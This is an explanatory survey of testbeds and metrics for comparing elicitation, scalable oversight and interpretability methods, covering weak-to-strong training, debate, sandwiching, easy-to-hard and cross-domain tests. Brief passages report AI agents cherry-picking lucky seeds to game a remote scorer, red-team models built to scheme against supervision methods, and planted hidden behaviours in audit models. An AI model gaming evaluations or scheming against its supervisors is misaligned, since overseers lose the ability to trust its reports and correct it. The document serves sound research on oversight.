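# Testbeds for comparing elicitation, scalable oversight and interpretability methods

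## What do these testbeds measure, and which methods do they compare?

AI safety researchers look for ways to get reliable answers from AI systems whose work people cannot check. They compare candidate methods in testbeds, each of which combines a task, a supervisor, a model to be supervised and a scoring rule. The experimenter knows the correct answers but uses them only for scoring, because they would not be available when the methods are used outside the laboratory.

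*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) illustrates the problem with a very capable model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Suppose an engineer asks the model whether the program is safe to run, and the model answers yes. The engineer cannot read a million lines, so they cannot tell whether the answer is true.

Three researchers might each propose a different remedy. The first would train the model further on smaller programs, which engineers can judge, in the hope that its answers about the large program will then reflect the information it has. The second would leave the model unchanged and help the engineer instead. Another copy of the model would look for security holes and argue that the program is unsafe, the original would reply, and the engineer would decide after reading the exchange. The third would record the model's activations,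 the numbers the network computes while processing text, and look for a pattern that correlates with insecure code.

### Three families of method

These proposals belong to three families: elicitation, scalable oversight and interpretability.

| Family | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Labels from a weak source, labels for easy cases only, or no correct labels | A trained or prompted model that answers by itself |
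| Scalable oversight | Interaction between a supervisor and one or more models | A better-informed verdict from the supervisor |
| Interpretability | The model's activations and weights | A hypothesis about the model |

Elicitation means getting a model to use or report what it already knows, by training, prompting or reading its activations. Its methods differ mainly in the labels they need. Weak-to-strong training uses labels from a weaker supervisor, including its mistakes. Easy-to-hard generalization uses reliable labels, but only for easy cases. Unsupervised elicitation uses no ground-truth labels and relies on signals such as the consistency of the model's answers. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) describes the aim of the last two methods as steering models on tasks beyond human supervision.

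*Confirmation bias* (2025) defines scalable oversight as the design of protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In debate, the best-known protocol, two models argue before a judge, who then decides. In self-critique, a model points out flaws in its own work.

Interpretability is the study of a model's activations and weights to find out what information it holds or why it behaves as it does. The result is a claim about the model, for instance that it detects a security hole that it does not report.

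These methods are hard to score on a common scale because their outputs differ. An experimenter can grade a trained model by its answers. A debate's verdict depends on the judge as well as the protocol, so the same debate may get a good grade with one judge and a poor one with another. An interpretability finding can be true without answering the engineer's question, since a model may represent insecurity in general and still be wrong about this program.

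Researchers studied scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization in different settings partly for a practical reason. Ansh pointed out in the LessWrong post *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* that a weak model must at least follow instructions before it can take part in an oversight protocol, but research on generalization is most interesting when the gap between the models is large. Burns and colleagues used supervisors at the level of GPT-2, which were far too weak to judge a debate, and the models that could judge one were then close to the frontier. Ansh nevertheless wanted the two approaches treated as a single research direction, with each method compared against baselines from the other approach.

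Methods from different families can also be combined. According to *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post on how the OpenAI work fits into wider alignment plans, either approach could in principle solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly. One combination in the post has people judge debates, an oversight protocol, and then uses their verdicts as labels in an elicitation method that trains a strong model to extend those judgments to new debates.

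A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Probes are both an elicitation method, because they learn from labels and produce answers, and an interpretability method, because they need access to the model's internals. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on correct labels for some of their language tasks and got 72% accuracy on average, against 82% when they trained the whole model. EleutherAI, an open research group, trained probes on weak labels instead, using activations from the middle of the model Llama 3 8B. On many datasets these probes did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. Both experiments evaluated probes by their answers, so they tested elicitation. Researchers can also use probes for interpretability, as evidence that a model's activations contain information missing from its output.

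### The parts of a testbed

Burns and colleagues wrote that their setup could compare scalable oversight methods with methods based on generalization. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the setup in the same three steps and names other papers that adopted it. It has these parts:

- The supervisor is a small language model, fine-tuned on correct labels. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text.)
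- The strong model is a larger pretrained model, which learns from the supervisor's predictions.
- The task is something with known answers. Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, a set of chess puzzles, and the prediction of which of two chatbot replies people prefer.
- The held-out ground truth is the set of correct answers that the experimenter keeps for scoring.
- The floor is the supervisor's own score on the test questions.
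- The strong ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. It stands for everything the model can do on the task.

Under Ansh's rule, only the weak model may train on correct labels, because it stands in for the human, who knows something about the task. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in two. They trained the small model on correct labels for one half, then used its predictions on the other half to train the strong model.

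Small breaches of this rule can change the results. Burns and colleagues tried stopping the strong model's training at the point where its accuracy on the correct test labels was highest. On the language tasks, this closed about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end did. They called it cheating, since nobody could find that point without the correct labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents invent the methods, and protected the labels more strictly by moving them out of the agents' working environment and behind a remote scorer. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and some of them cherry-picked lucky random seeds. Unlimited access to a scorer reveals some information about the labels, even if the scorer returns only a single number each time.

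### Performance gap recovered

The usual score in these testbeds is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between floor and ceiling that a method closes:

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the strong model reaches 72% with the method under test, and the same model reaches 80% when trained on correct labels. The method has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model only matched its supervisor, and 1 means the method did as well as training on correct labels. PGR is negative when the strong model does worse than its supervisor.

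On a single testbed with a fixed floor and ceiling, PGR ranks methods exactly as accuracy does. It becomes useful when researchers want to combine results from several tasks, because 72% accuracy may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Researchers can also use it to compare quite different methods. Wen and colleagues scored five baselines this way: training on weak labels, training only on the weak labels that the supervisor was confident about, unsupervised elicitation, prompting, and an oversight method in which the strong model learns to act as a critic that assists the weak teacher. They also scored a method that one of the agents devised, which uses a probe on the strong model's activations to decide which training examples to trust, and it reached a PGR of 0.93.

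PGR divides by the gap between floor and ceiling, so when the gap is small, even a small error in the method's measured accuracy changes PGR a lot. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error on a test of 1,000 questions is about 1.3 points. An error of that size shifts PGR by about 0.06 if the gap is 20 points and by more than 0.6 if the gap is 2 points, not counting any error in the floor and ceiling.

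EleutherAI had this problem with some of its 25 language datasets. On four of them, the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999, on a measure where 1 is perfect, and the team left those four out of its other results. One of its graphs of probe results also cuts off some extremely low values. A few such cases can strongly affect a plain average across datasets, which is a good reason to report medians, as Burns and colleagues did for their language tasks. Wen and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing two models with a substantial gap between them, of about half a billion and 4 billion parameters, and checking that the smaller one did better than chance.

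A method can also raise the ceiling. Burns and colleagues gave the strong model extra training on the text of chatbot conversations, without showing it which replies people had preferred. This improved both the model trained on weak labels and the model trained on correct labels. In the example above, suppose such a step lifts the method from 72% to 75% and the ceiling from 80% to 85%. PGR rises from 0.6 to 0.75 if measured against the old ceiling, but stays at 0.6 (15/25) against the new one. The strong model has improved, but weak supervision recovers no larger a share of the gap. Burns and colleagues used the new ceiling and still found that PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

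The usual ceiling, a strong model's score after training on correct labels, may not be the highest score it can reach. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports averages over 12 pairs of models and 15 language datasets. Before any training on the task, the strong models scored 75.1%. The weak supervisors, which had been fine-tuned for the task, scored 4.1 points higher. Learning from these supervisors raised the strong models' score by 7.4 points, and training on correct labels raised it by 11.2. But the weak models also got some questions right that the strong ones missed even after training on correct labels, and a student that also learned all of this knowledge could gain 14.1 points. On these averages, PGR is about 0.46 with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with the higher one. The word "elicitation" fits the lower ceiling better, because anything above it is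 knowledge that the strong model got from its supervisor.

Using the supervisor's score as the floor also hides whether training helped the strong model. In the chess experiments, some strong models did worse after learning from a much weaker supervisor than they did with no training on the puzzles. In the earlier example, the supervisor scored 60% and the method 72%. If the strong model would have scored 74% untrained, the method lowered its score by 2 points, yet PGR is still 0.6. A testbed therefore needs to report the untrained model's score alongside the supervisor's.

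### Judges and audits

A debate judge's accuracy can be put on the same scale once someone has measured a floor and a ceiling for the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) measured both, using questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. A model judge given only the question and two possible answers was right 48% of the time. A judge that also read a debate was right 75.6% of the time, and one given the full story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore closed 27.6 points of the 44.5-point gap, or 0.62 of it. Consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong, raised accuracy to 54%, closing about 0.13 of the gap.

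A PGR of 0.62 in this experiment does not measure the same achievement as a PGR of 0.62 in a weak-to-strong experiment. The judge here lacks the story but is otherwise about as capable as the debaters, while the gap in weak-to-strong experiments is between a small model and a large one. The human ceiling is also uncertain, because Khan and colleagues did not run human judges with access to the story. They cited an earlier figure of 89%, which they expected to be too low for their selection of questions. Human judges scored 60% without help and 88% with debate, so PGR is 0.97 if the ceiling is 89% and 0.70 if it is 100%.

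A protocol can also score well on accuracy without providing any oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks any answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose, it argued for the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score very well. They propose measuring how much a model gains by arguing for a true answer instead of a false one. If the judge gives probability 0.8 to a true answer when the model argues for it, and 0.6 to a false answer when the model argues for that, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. This seems a better measure of an oversight protocol, but it requires a model that argues for an answer, so it can't be applied to probes.

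*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) replaces accuracy with macro-F1 for a related reason. Its judges decide whether a proposed solution is correct. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate. Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two, which gives that same judge about 0.41.

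Researchers often test interpretability methods with audits, in which an investigator looks for a behaviour that was deliberately trained into a model. Anthropic released 56 such models as AuditBench. The planted behaviour is the ground truth, and the natural score is the share of audits in which the investigator finds it. Audits have no obvious equivalent of the ceiling set by training on correct labels, because an investigator who already knows the planted behaviour scores 100% by definition. The floor depends on how many guesses the investigator may make and how closely a guess must match. Success rates can rank methods on the same set of models, but a 40% success rate is not comparable to a PGR of 0.4.

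### What makes a comparison fair

A comparison is fair for choosing between methods if their ranking does not depend on features of the testbed that the real problem lacks. Part of this is giving each method equal resources, which is relatively easy. For example, Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words, so two debaters could not give the judge more text than one consultant.

An unrealistic testbed can still rank methods correctly if it affects them all equally. If its questions are so easy that every method gains 10 points, the scores are too optimistic but the ranking doesn't change. The ranking can be wrong when a feature of the testbed helps some methods more than others. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretraining leakage, where the strong model has already seen human-level answers to the task, helps prompting more than fine-tuning. They also warn about imitation saliency,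 which is how readily a strong model represents its supervisor's way of answering and so copies the supervisor's errors. Future models may copy people more readily than today's strong models copy weak ones, which would hurt methods that train directly on the supervisor's labels. They generally advise listing such differences, changing them one at a time and checking whether the results hold.

A testbed can also make a method look worse than it is. Ansh discusses tests in which a red team prepares a model that schemes, meaning that it deliberately undermines the methods meant to supervise it, and the method being tested has to work anyway. When the method reads activations, the red team must be free to shape the model's internals, or it could not attack the method at all. Ansh doubts that a real scheming model would have that much control over its own internals. If it would not, methods that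 read internals would fail such a test more often than they would fail in use.

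## How can researchers check a method when its supervisor cannot know the answer?

Researchers can't tell whether a new method makes a model's answers more accurate if nobody can check those answers. They therefore test methods on questions that somebody can answer, but choose a supervisor who can't. The supervisor may be a person without the relevant training, a small model, or a capable judge who has not seen the evidence. Researchers can also provide correct labels only for easy questions, or train a model in one domain and test it in another. These designs reproduce different parts of the real difficulty, and most suit only some kinds of method.

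### People who know less than the model

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. It uses a model that is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then score the result.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a lot of outdated research and uninformed social media posts. The test is whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only the answers that stay the same. Clinicians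 would then judge the advice.

Sandwiching needs a model that could do the task but doesn't do it reliably. If the model lacks the knowledge, no supervisor can elicit it. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable if a modest intervention, such as showing it some good examples, can make it perform well. They call a capable model misaligned if it performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task.

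The full protocol has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts then compare it with a model they supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the technique and start again. They hope to find a technique that works on the first attempt, because outside the laboratory no experts will be available to point out mistakes afterwards.

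Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, using existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants could chat with the model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, but could not retrain it or inspect its internals. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which has questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, though reading such a story takes 15 to 30.

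Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it. In each group, one person did far better than the others without help (84% on MMLU, for example, against an average of 57% for the other four). Bowman and colleagues left these two people out, since they also outperformed the model and so broke the premise of the experiment. The others scored as follows:

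| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model did at its best. PGR is 0.55 on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY when the floor is the unaided person's score and the ceiling is the experts' score. It falls to 0.40 and 0.37 when the floor is the model's best score. The lower figures seem fairer, because good prompting can reach the model's best score without an oversight method. The 90% ceiling for MMLU is only a guess at what a committee of experts would score.

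Bowman and colleagues concluded that researchers could usefully study oversight with existing models and datasets, but not that chatting with a model is adequate oversight. When the group's vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no real supervisor would. They probably learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

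Participants thought cross-examining the assistant had helped them do well. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses their data and suggests a simpler explanation, since they could have beaten both the model and their own unaided scores by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. On MMLU, they were also less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond a single exchange. This doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations.

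A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could raise scores. Suppose a participant knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, scoring 55% alone. Suppose also that the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the participant knows the answer. A participant who copies the model whenever they don't know the answer will score 76% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) without catching any of the model's mistakes. That is very close to the result on MMLU. The strategy is also a poor basis for oversight, because its benefit disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

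*Confirmation bias* also reports new experiments designed to limit this effect. In one, 192 people answered questions that were difficult without specialist knowledge, with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. They knew the model was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong but gave no advantage overall. In another experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were false.

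Sandwiching with people is the only one of these designs that includes real human weaknesses, such as a tendency to believe a model that sounds confident. It can't test a model that is better than every expert, because nobody could score the result. The original version allows all three families of methods, since non-experts may retrain the model, debate with it or study its activations. The simplified version allows only methods that work through conversation. Both versions are slow, and the main results of Bowman and colleagues come from eight people.

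### Small models in place of people

Bowman also considered "artificial sandwiching", in which a weaker language model replaces the non-expert. Experiments that take weeks with people would take hours. The weaker model must be unable to do the task alone, yet good enough to play the human's part, for instance by asking sensible questions or judging an argument. For example, a model that can only read short texts might question one that has read a long document.

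Bowman's main worry was that there may be no conflict between the two models. If they differ only in ability, the weak model should just ask the strong one for the answer and accept it. The experiment would then reward deference, and a protocol that taught the weak model to distrust the strong one would seem to have no benefit. Experimenters can create a conflict by telling the strong model to defend a wrong answer, as they do in debate. This suits protocols that are already partly adversarial, but it is harder to see how to do it for the others.

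Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can discover what a person wants. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a sandwiching experiment to test this. The supervisor is a non-expert user who wants a particular website but can't write a professional specification for it. A model plays this user, working from a detailed specification that the researchers based on a real website. Their method divides the project into small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them, though the user can also reply that they don't know or don't care. Another model then checks how many of the user's requirements appear in the finished document.

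On 37 test cases, this method satisfied 55% of the requirements when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the document, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline, because Google's coding tool reached 46% with no conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 the new method reached 62%, only 2 points more than Anthropic's coding tool reached without asking the user anything. Zhou and colleagues checked their simulated users against real ones, but a simulated user has the whole specification and only acts as a novice, so it may recognise a good option that a real novice would miss.

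In the weak-to-strong design of Burns and colleagues, a large model trains on a small model's labels, with no conversation between them. The large model might learn to copy its supervisor, mistakes included, since the training rewards exactly that. Or it might work out what task the supervisor was attempting and apply its own knowledge to it. Its score on the held-out ground truth shows how far it did one or the other. In almost all of the experiments, the large model ended up more accurate than its supervisor.

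Burns and colleagues took three precautions that are easy to overlook. They kept questions about the same passage together when they split the data, because a supervisor that trained on one question about a passage and then labelled another could have produced unrealistically good labels. They turned every language task into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so that guessing always scores 50%. They also set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end, because they checked methods against the correct labels many times during development and might otherwise have chosen methods that happened to suit the questions they kept looking at.

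This design reproduces the problem of learning from labels with systematic mistakes, although a small model makes the mistakes instead of a person. Burns and colleagues suggest checking the results by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise today's strongest models. The strong model in this design doesn't try to mislead its supervisor, and could do so only if someone trained it to. A problem similar to Bowman's worry about deference arises if the large model readily gives its best answer when prompted, because that leaves nothing for the weak labels to elicit.

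Elicitation methods, including probes, fit the weak-to-strong design best. Oversight protocols fit only if the supervisor is large enough to follow an argument, and interpretability methods fit only if they produce answers to the test questions.

### Capable judges who lack information

An experimenter can also withhold information from a judge who is as capable as the model. In Khan and colleagues' short-story experiments, the debaters had read the story but the judge had not. Bowman and colleagues' five-minute limit on QuALITY is a milder version of this.

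Researchers can study debate by withholding a text from a capable judge, who can still follow the whole debate, whereas a supervisor much less intelligent than the debaters may be unable to. They can narrow the gap between judge and debaters by revealing more of the text or allowing more time, and anyone who reads the whole text can usually determine the right answer.

The judge is more like a manager who relies on reports from a site they can't visit than like the engineer with a million lines of code, who has all the evidence but can't understand it.

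Notes from Bowman and colleagues' participants show that they checked the assistant differently depending on whether they had a text to search. For the stories, they asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the text. Even when the assistant paraphrased, it often mentioned something distinctive that they could search for, such as a radium gun. For the exam questions, which came with no text, they resorted to strategies such as asking about each option separately, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself.

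Methods that help people find the relevant passage will tend to do well when the supervisor only lacks information, but they may do much worse when the supervisor could read the passage and still not know what it implies. Elasky and colleagues asked debate judges to assess proposed solutions to problems, which is closer to the second case.

Interactive oversight methods suit this design best. Training on the supervisor's unaided labels makes little sense here, because without the story, Khan and colleagues' model judge did no better than guessing. Researchers could instead train a strong model on judges' verdicts after a debate, or apply unsupervised elicitation to a model that has read the story. Even among oversight methods, a result for one may not hold for another. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that the experiments used to study debate don't generalize to other protocols.

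### Correct labels for easy questions only

In the easy-to-hard design, experimenters rank questions by difficulty, train a model on easy ones with correct labels, and test it on hard ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, did this with four question-answering datasets. For school mathematics problems, they counted solutions with two or three steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. In science subjects, they trained on high-school questions and tested on college ones. Their score is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

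SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three terms are scores on the hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" are the model's scores after training on easy or hard questions, and "untrained" is the same model's score without training. Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard test questions right with no training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones. SGR is then (58 − 50)/(60 − 50), or 0.8. Unlike PGR, SGR uses the strong model's own untrained score as the floor, so it shows whether training helped.

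In most of Hase and colleagues' experiments, SGR was between 0.7 and 1, but a high SGR doesn't imply a large improvement. If the three scores were 50%, 52% and 52.5%, SGR would again be 0.8, although training had raised the score by at most 2.5 percentage points. The high SGR would only mean that hard labels weren't much more useful than easy ones.

The results also depend on how difficulty is measured. Hase and colleagues used six measures based on people, including school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps and question length, and a seventh based on how well models learn to predict the answer. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty without human opinion. They collected thousands of language models' answers to six datasets and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates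 each question's difficulty from who gets it right. They found that training on either easy or hard questions did not bring consistent improvements across the full range of difficulty.

For oversight, human difficulty is the more relevant kind because people have to supply the labels, but it is also harder to measure. Burns and colleagues asked GPT-4 which question in each pair was easier. It tended to rate long questions as harder, but some of these were easier for small models because they gave more context. Training on the questions that GPT-4 rated as easy gave very good results on those it rated as hard, possibly just because the ratings were noisy. If some hard questions are wrongly rated as easy, the model trains on labels it was supposed to do without.

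Chess has better data because the website Lichess rates each puzzle by how human players fare against it, on the same scale it uses for players. Burns and colleagues trained models on puzzles below various cutoffs, between 800 and 1,300, and tested them on puzzles above 2,000. The models improved on the average puzzle, and often on puzzles well above the cutoff, but on the hardest ones they did no better than with no puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse. Hase and colleagues also saw signs that performance declines when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions becomes large enough. This is a bad sign for the real problem, where the gap might be larger than any in these datasets.

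Even with a perfect measure of difficulty, the experimenter decides which questions are easy and knows that their labels are right, but a real supervisor has to choose the easy questions without an answer key and may be confidently wrong about one that only looks easy. The design therefore suits people who know the limits of their own knowledge, and the experiments with human participants suggest that people often misjudge those limits.

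Researchers can compare elicitation methods directly here. Hase and colleagues tested prompting with examples, linear probes and fine-tuning on the same splits. Oversight protocols have no obvious role, since there is no supervisor to help on the hard questions. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) comes closer to oversight by training an evaluator on easy tasks and using it to supervise another model on hard ones. The evaluator either picks the best of several solutions or provides the reward for further training.

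### Training in one domain and testing in another

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out a remaining problem. If nobody can evaluate a model on the true task, nobody can directly measure whether training on an easier one has generalized to it. Researchers can get better at evaluating the true task, perhaps with scalable oversight, or learn enough about generalization to predict it.

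Clymer favours testing safety techniques on analogous problems that are easier to grade, and compares this to how aerospace engineers test aircraft parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers before flying them. Developers could check whether they can control how a model generalizes between two domains where they know the answers. If they can't, they have little reason to expect success in domains where they don't know the answers. Audits of models with planted behaviours rely on a similar analogy.

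In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) assembled 69 such pairs of domains. Their experiments use reward models, which choose the better of two responses to an instruction. A method may train the model on the first domain, the source, and must then do well on the second, the target. Some pairs involve a big jump, such as from Python programming to American history, or from English instructions to Spanish ones. Others test for a specific mistake, such as preferring an answer that flatters the user.

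The rules are stricter than in an ordinary benchmark. A method may process only one target example at a time. Otherwise it could sort all the responses into two groups and work out which group is which, which would be unrealistically easy because the datasets pair clearly good responses with clearly bad ones. The rules also restrict generating extra training data, because this might make the source more like the target and so remove the difference that the test depends on.

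Scores are relative to what the model can do. For each target, Clymer and colleagues estimated a ceiling by training on up to 650 examples from the target itself, or from a cleaned-up version of it. They took as a baseline the untrained model's habit of preferring whichever response it finds less surprising as text. Their main score, differential elicitation, is:

(method − baseline) / ceiling

If a method gets 60% of the target examples right, the baseline gets 50% and the ceiling is 90%, the score is (60 − 50)/90, or 11%. Because the baseline is not subtracted from the denominator, even a method that reached the ceiling would score only 44%.

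After training on Python problems, a model with 30 billion parameters chose the better answer to history questions 84% of the time, but it had apparently not learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction. When the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it, models often preferred the disobedient response. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. Across all the target examples, the trained model agreed with the untrained baseline 70% of the time and with the correct answer 66% of the time. Clymer and colleagues suspect the model had learned to recognise the kind of character who usually writes helpful text on the internet.

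They then selected 15 difficult pairs as a benchmark and compared seven methods on them. The best was mass mean shift, which looks for the direction in the model's activations that separates good responses from bad ones. It scored 12% out of a possible 48%, and was at or only slightly above chance on 6 of the 15 pairs. LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, scored 4%. When the methods were trained and tested on the same kind of data, LoRA was 94% accurate and mass mean shift 86%, so a researcher who had tested only within one domain would have picked the wrong method for this benchmark.

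However, the comparison isn't quite fair to LoRA. Clymer and colleagues used LoRA as their standard fine-tuning method and chose the 15 pairs partly because it did badly on them. Across all the pairs that simply involve a big jump, the two methods tied at 7%. On the pairs that test for a specific mistake, mass mean shift still led, 14% to 9%. Mass mean shift probably does have an advantage on problems of that kind, but the headline figures may exaggerate it.

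Researchers who can't afford large models may be able to learn from smaller ones. Across the 69 pairs, the accuracy of a model with 13 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.95 with that of the 30-billion one, and the correlation was still 0.74 for a 3-billion model. These models differ in size by at most a factor of about ten, so the result is only weak evidence about much larger jumps.

Cross-domain tests recreate a situation developers face, in which they must trust a model in domains where they haven't trained it. The tests can include many different shifts between domains, which is useful when nobody knows which one most resembles the shift to superhuman tasks. But a model can do well on all these datasets by imitating human judgment, which won't suffice where human judgment fails. Researchers can use this design to test fine-tuning, prompting and methods that read activations, but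 not debate, at least under the GENIES rules, because no supervisor takes part after training.

The table compares the designs.

| Design | Real difficulty it reproduces | What it leaves out | Methods that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching with people | Human ignorance and misplaced trust | Models better than every expert | All three families, but only conversation in the simplified version |
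| Artificial sandwiching | A supervisor with less ability than the model | Human errors, and a conflict between the models unless someone adds it | Oversight, especially adversarial protocols |
| Weak-to-strong training | Labels with systematic mistakes | Human errors, help for the supervisor, deception | Elicitation, including probes; oversight if the supervisor can follow it |
| Withheld information | Claims that the supervisor can't check directly | Evidence that the supervisor can see but not understand | Oversight; elicitation without the judge's unaided labels |
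| Easy-to-hard training | No labels for the hardest cases | Mistakes in the labels, and doubt about which cases are easy | Elicitation, including probes and trained evaluators |
| Analogous domains | Use of a model where nobody has trained it | Tasks beyond human judgment | Elicitation, including methods that read activations |

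## Which elicitation methods win, and does the order survive harder data?

No elicitation method has performed best everywhere, even on tidy datasets. In 2023, Burns and colleagues started with plain fine-tuning, in which a strong model trains on a weak model's labels. On their language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4's own ceiling. The share recovered, called performance gap recovered (PGR), was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and it rose with the size of either model.

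The pattern was different in chess, where PGR was sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size but near zero with the smallest supervisors, and it fell as the student got larger. When the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, PGR was about 10% and almost never above 20%. That result matters most for alignment, because developers train chatbots using models that make this kind of prediction.

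### Two ways to improve on plain fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning penalises the strong model for disagreeing with its supervisor, even when the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary confidence loss, which also rewards the model for being confident in its own answers:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, s)

Here f is the strong model's probability that the answer is yes, w is the weak supervisor's probability, and s is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The formula amounts to training on a blended label, (1 − α)w + αs, where α sets how much the strong model's own prediction counts.

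Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the strong model gives it 0.2. Plain fine-tuning pulls the strong model towards 0.7. If α is 0.75 and the strong model's "no" counts as 0, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.175, so the strong model keeps its answer. Burns and colleagues used an α of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels have the most influence at the start.

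With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The method also rounds the strong model's predictions so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". That is right for these datasets because Burns and colleagues had balanced them, but a real user might not know the correct proportion. Using this proportion usually made little difference, but improved the results significantly in a few settings.

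Later experiments with smaller models found less benefit from the confidence loss. In EleutherAI's tests, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student, it beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI noted that Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect at about this size. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports four experiments in which GPT-2 supervised a newer language model. The confidence loss lowered PGR slightly in all four, for instance from 16.7% to 15.1% with Llama 3.1 8B. It raised PGR in four experiments with image models, in one case from 14.3% to 22.3%. Another method, RAVEN, which uses three weak supervisors at once, came first in all eight experiments, though in four of them it led by less than a point.

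The other main improvement was bootstrapping, in which the smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for a larger one still, instead of the smallest supervising the largest directly. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess with two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles for each step. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student, whereas it levelled off under plain fine-tuning. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on chatbot preferences. This makes sense because chess was the only task where PGR fell as the gap between the models grew, so it was the only one where several small steps had a clear advantage over one large one.

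Many other ideas failed. Stronger regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training labels too closely, did not significantly improve results. Training only on the weak supervisor's most confident labels helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. *Trust Functions* (2026) also uses weak labels selectively, with a method that learns when to trust the weak supervisor.

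### Prompts and probes against fine-tuning

Burns and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven of the language tasks, using prompts with either no examples or five labelled ones. With correct labels, five-example prompts did badly on most model sizes but became competitive with fine-tuning on the largest models, so a comparison limited to small models would have underrated prompting. The pattern was similar with weak labels. For the largest students, prompting matched or beat plain fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both.

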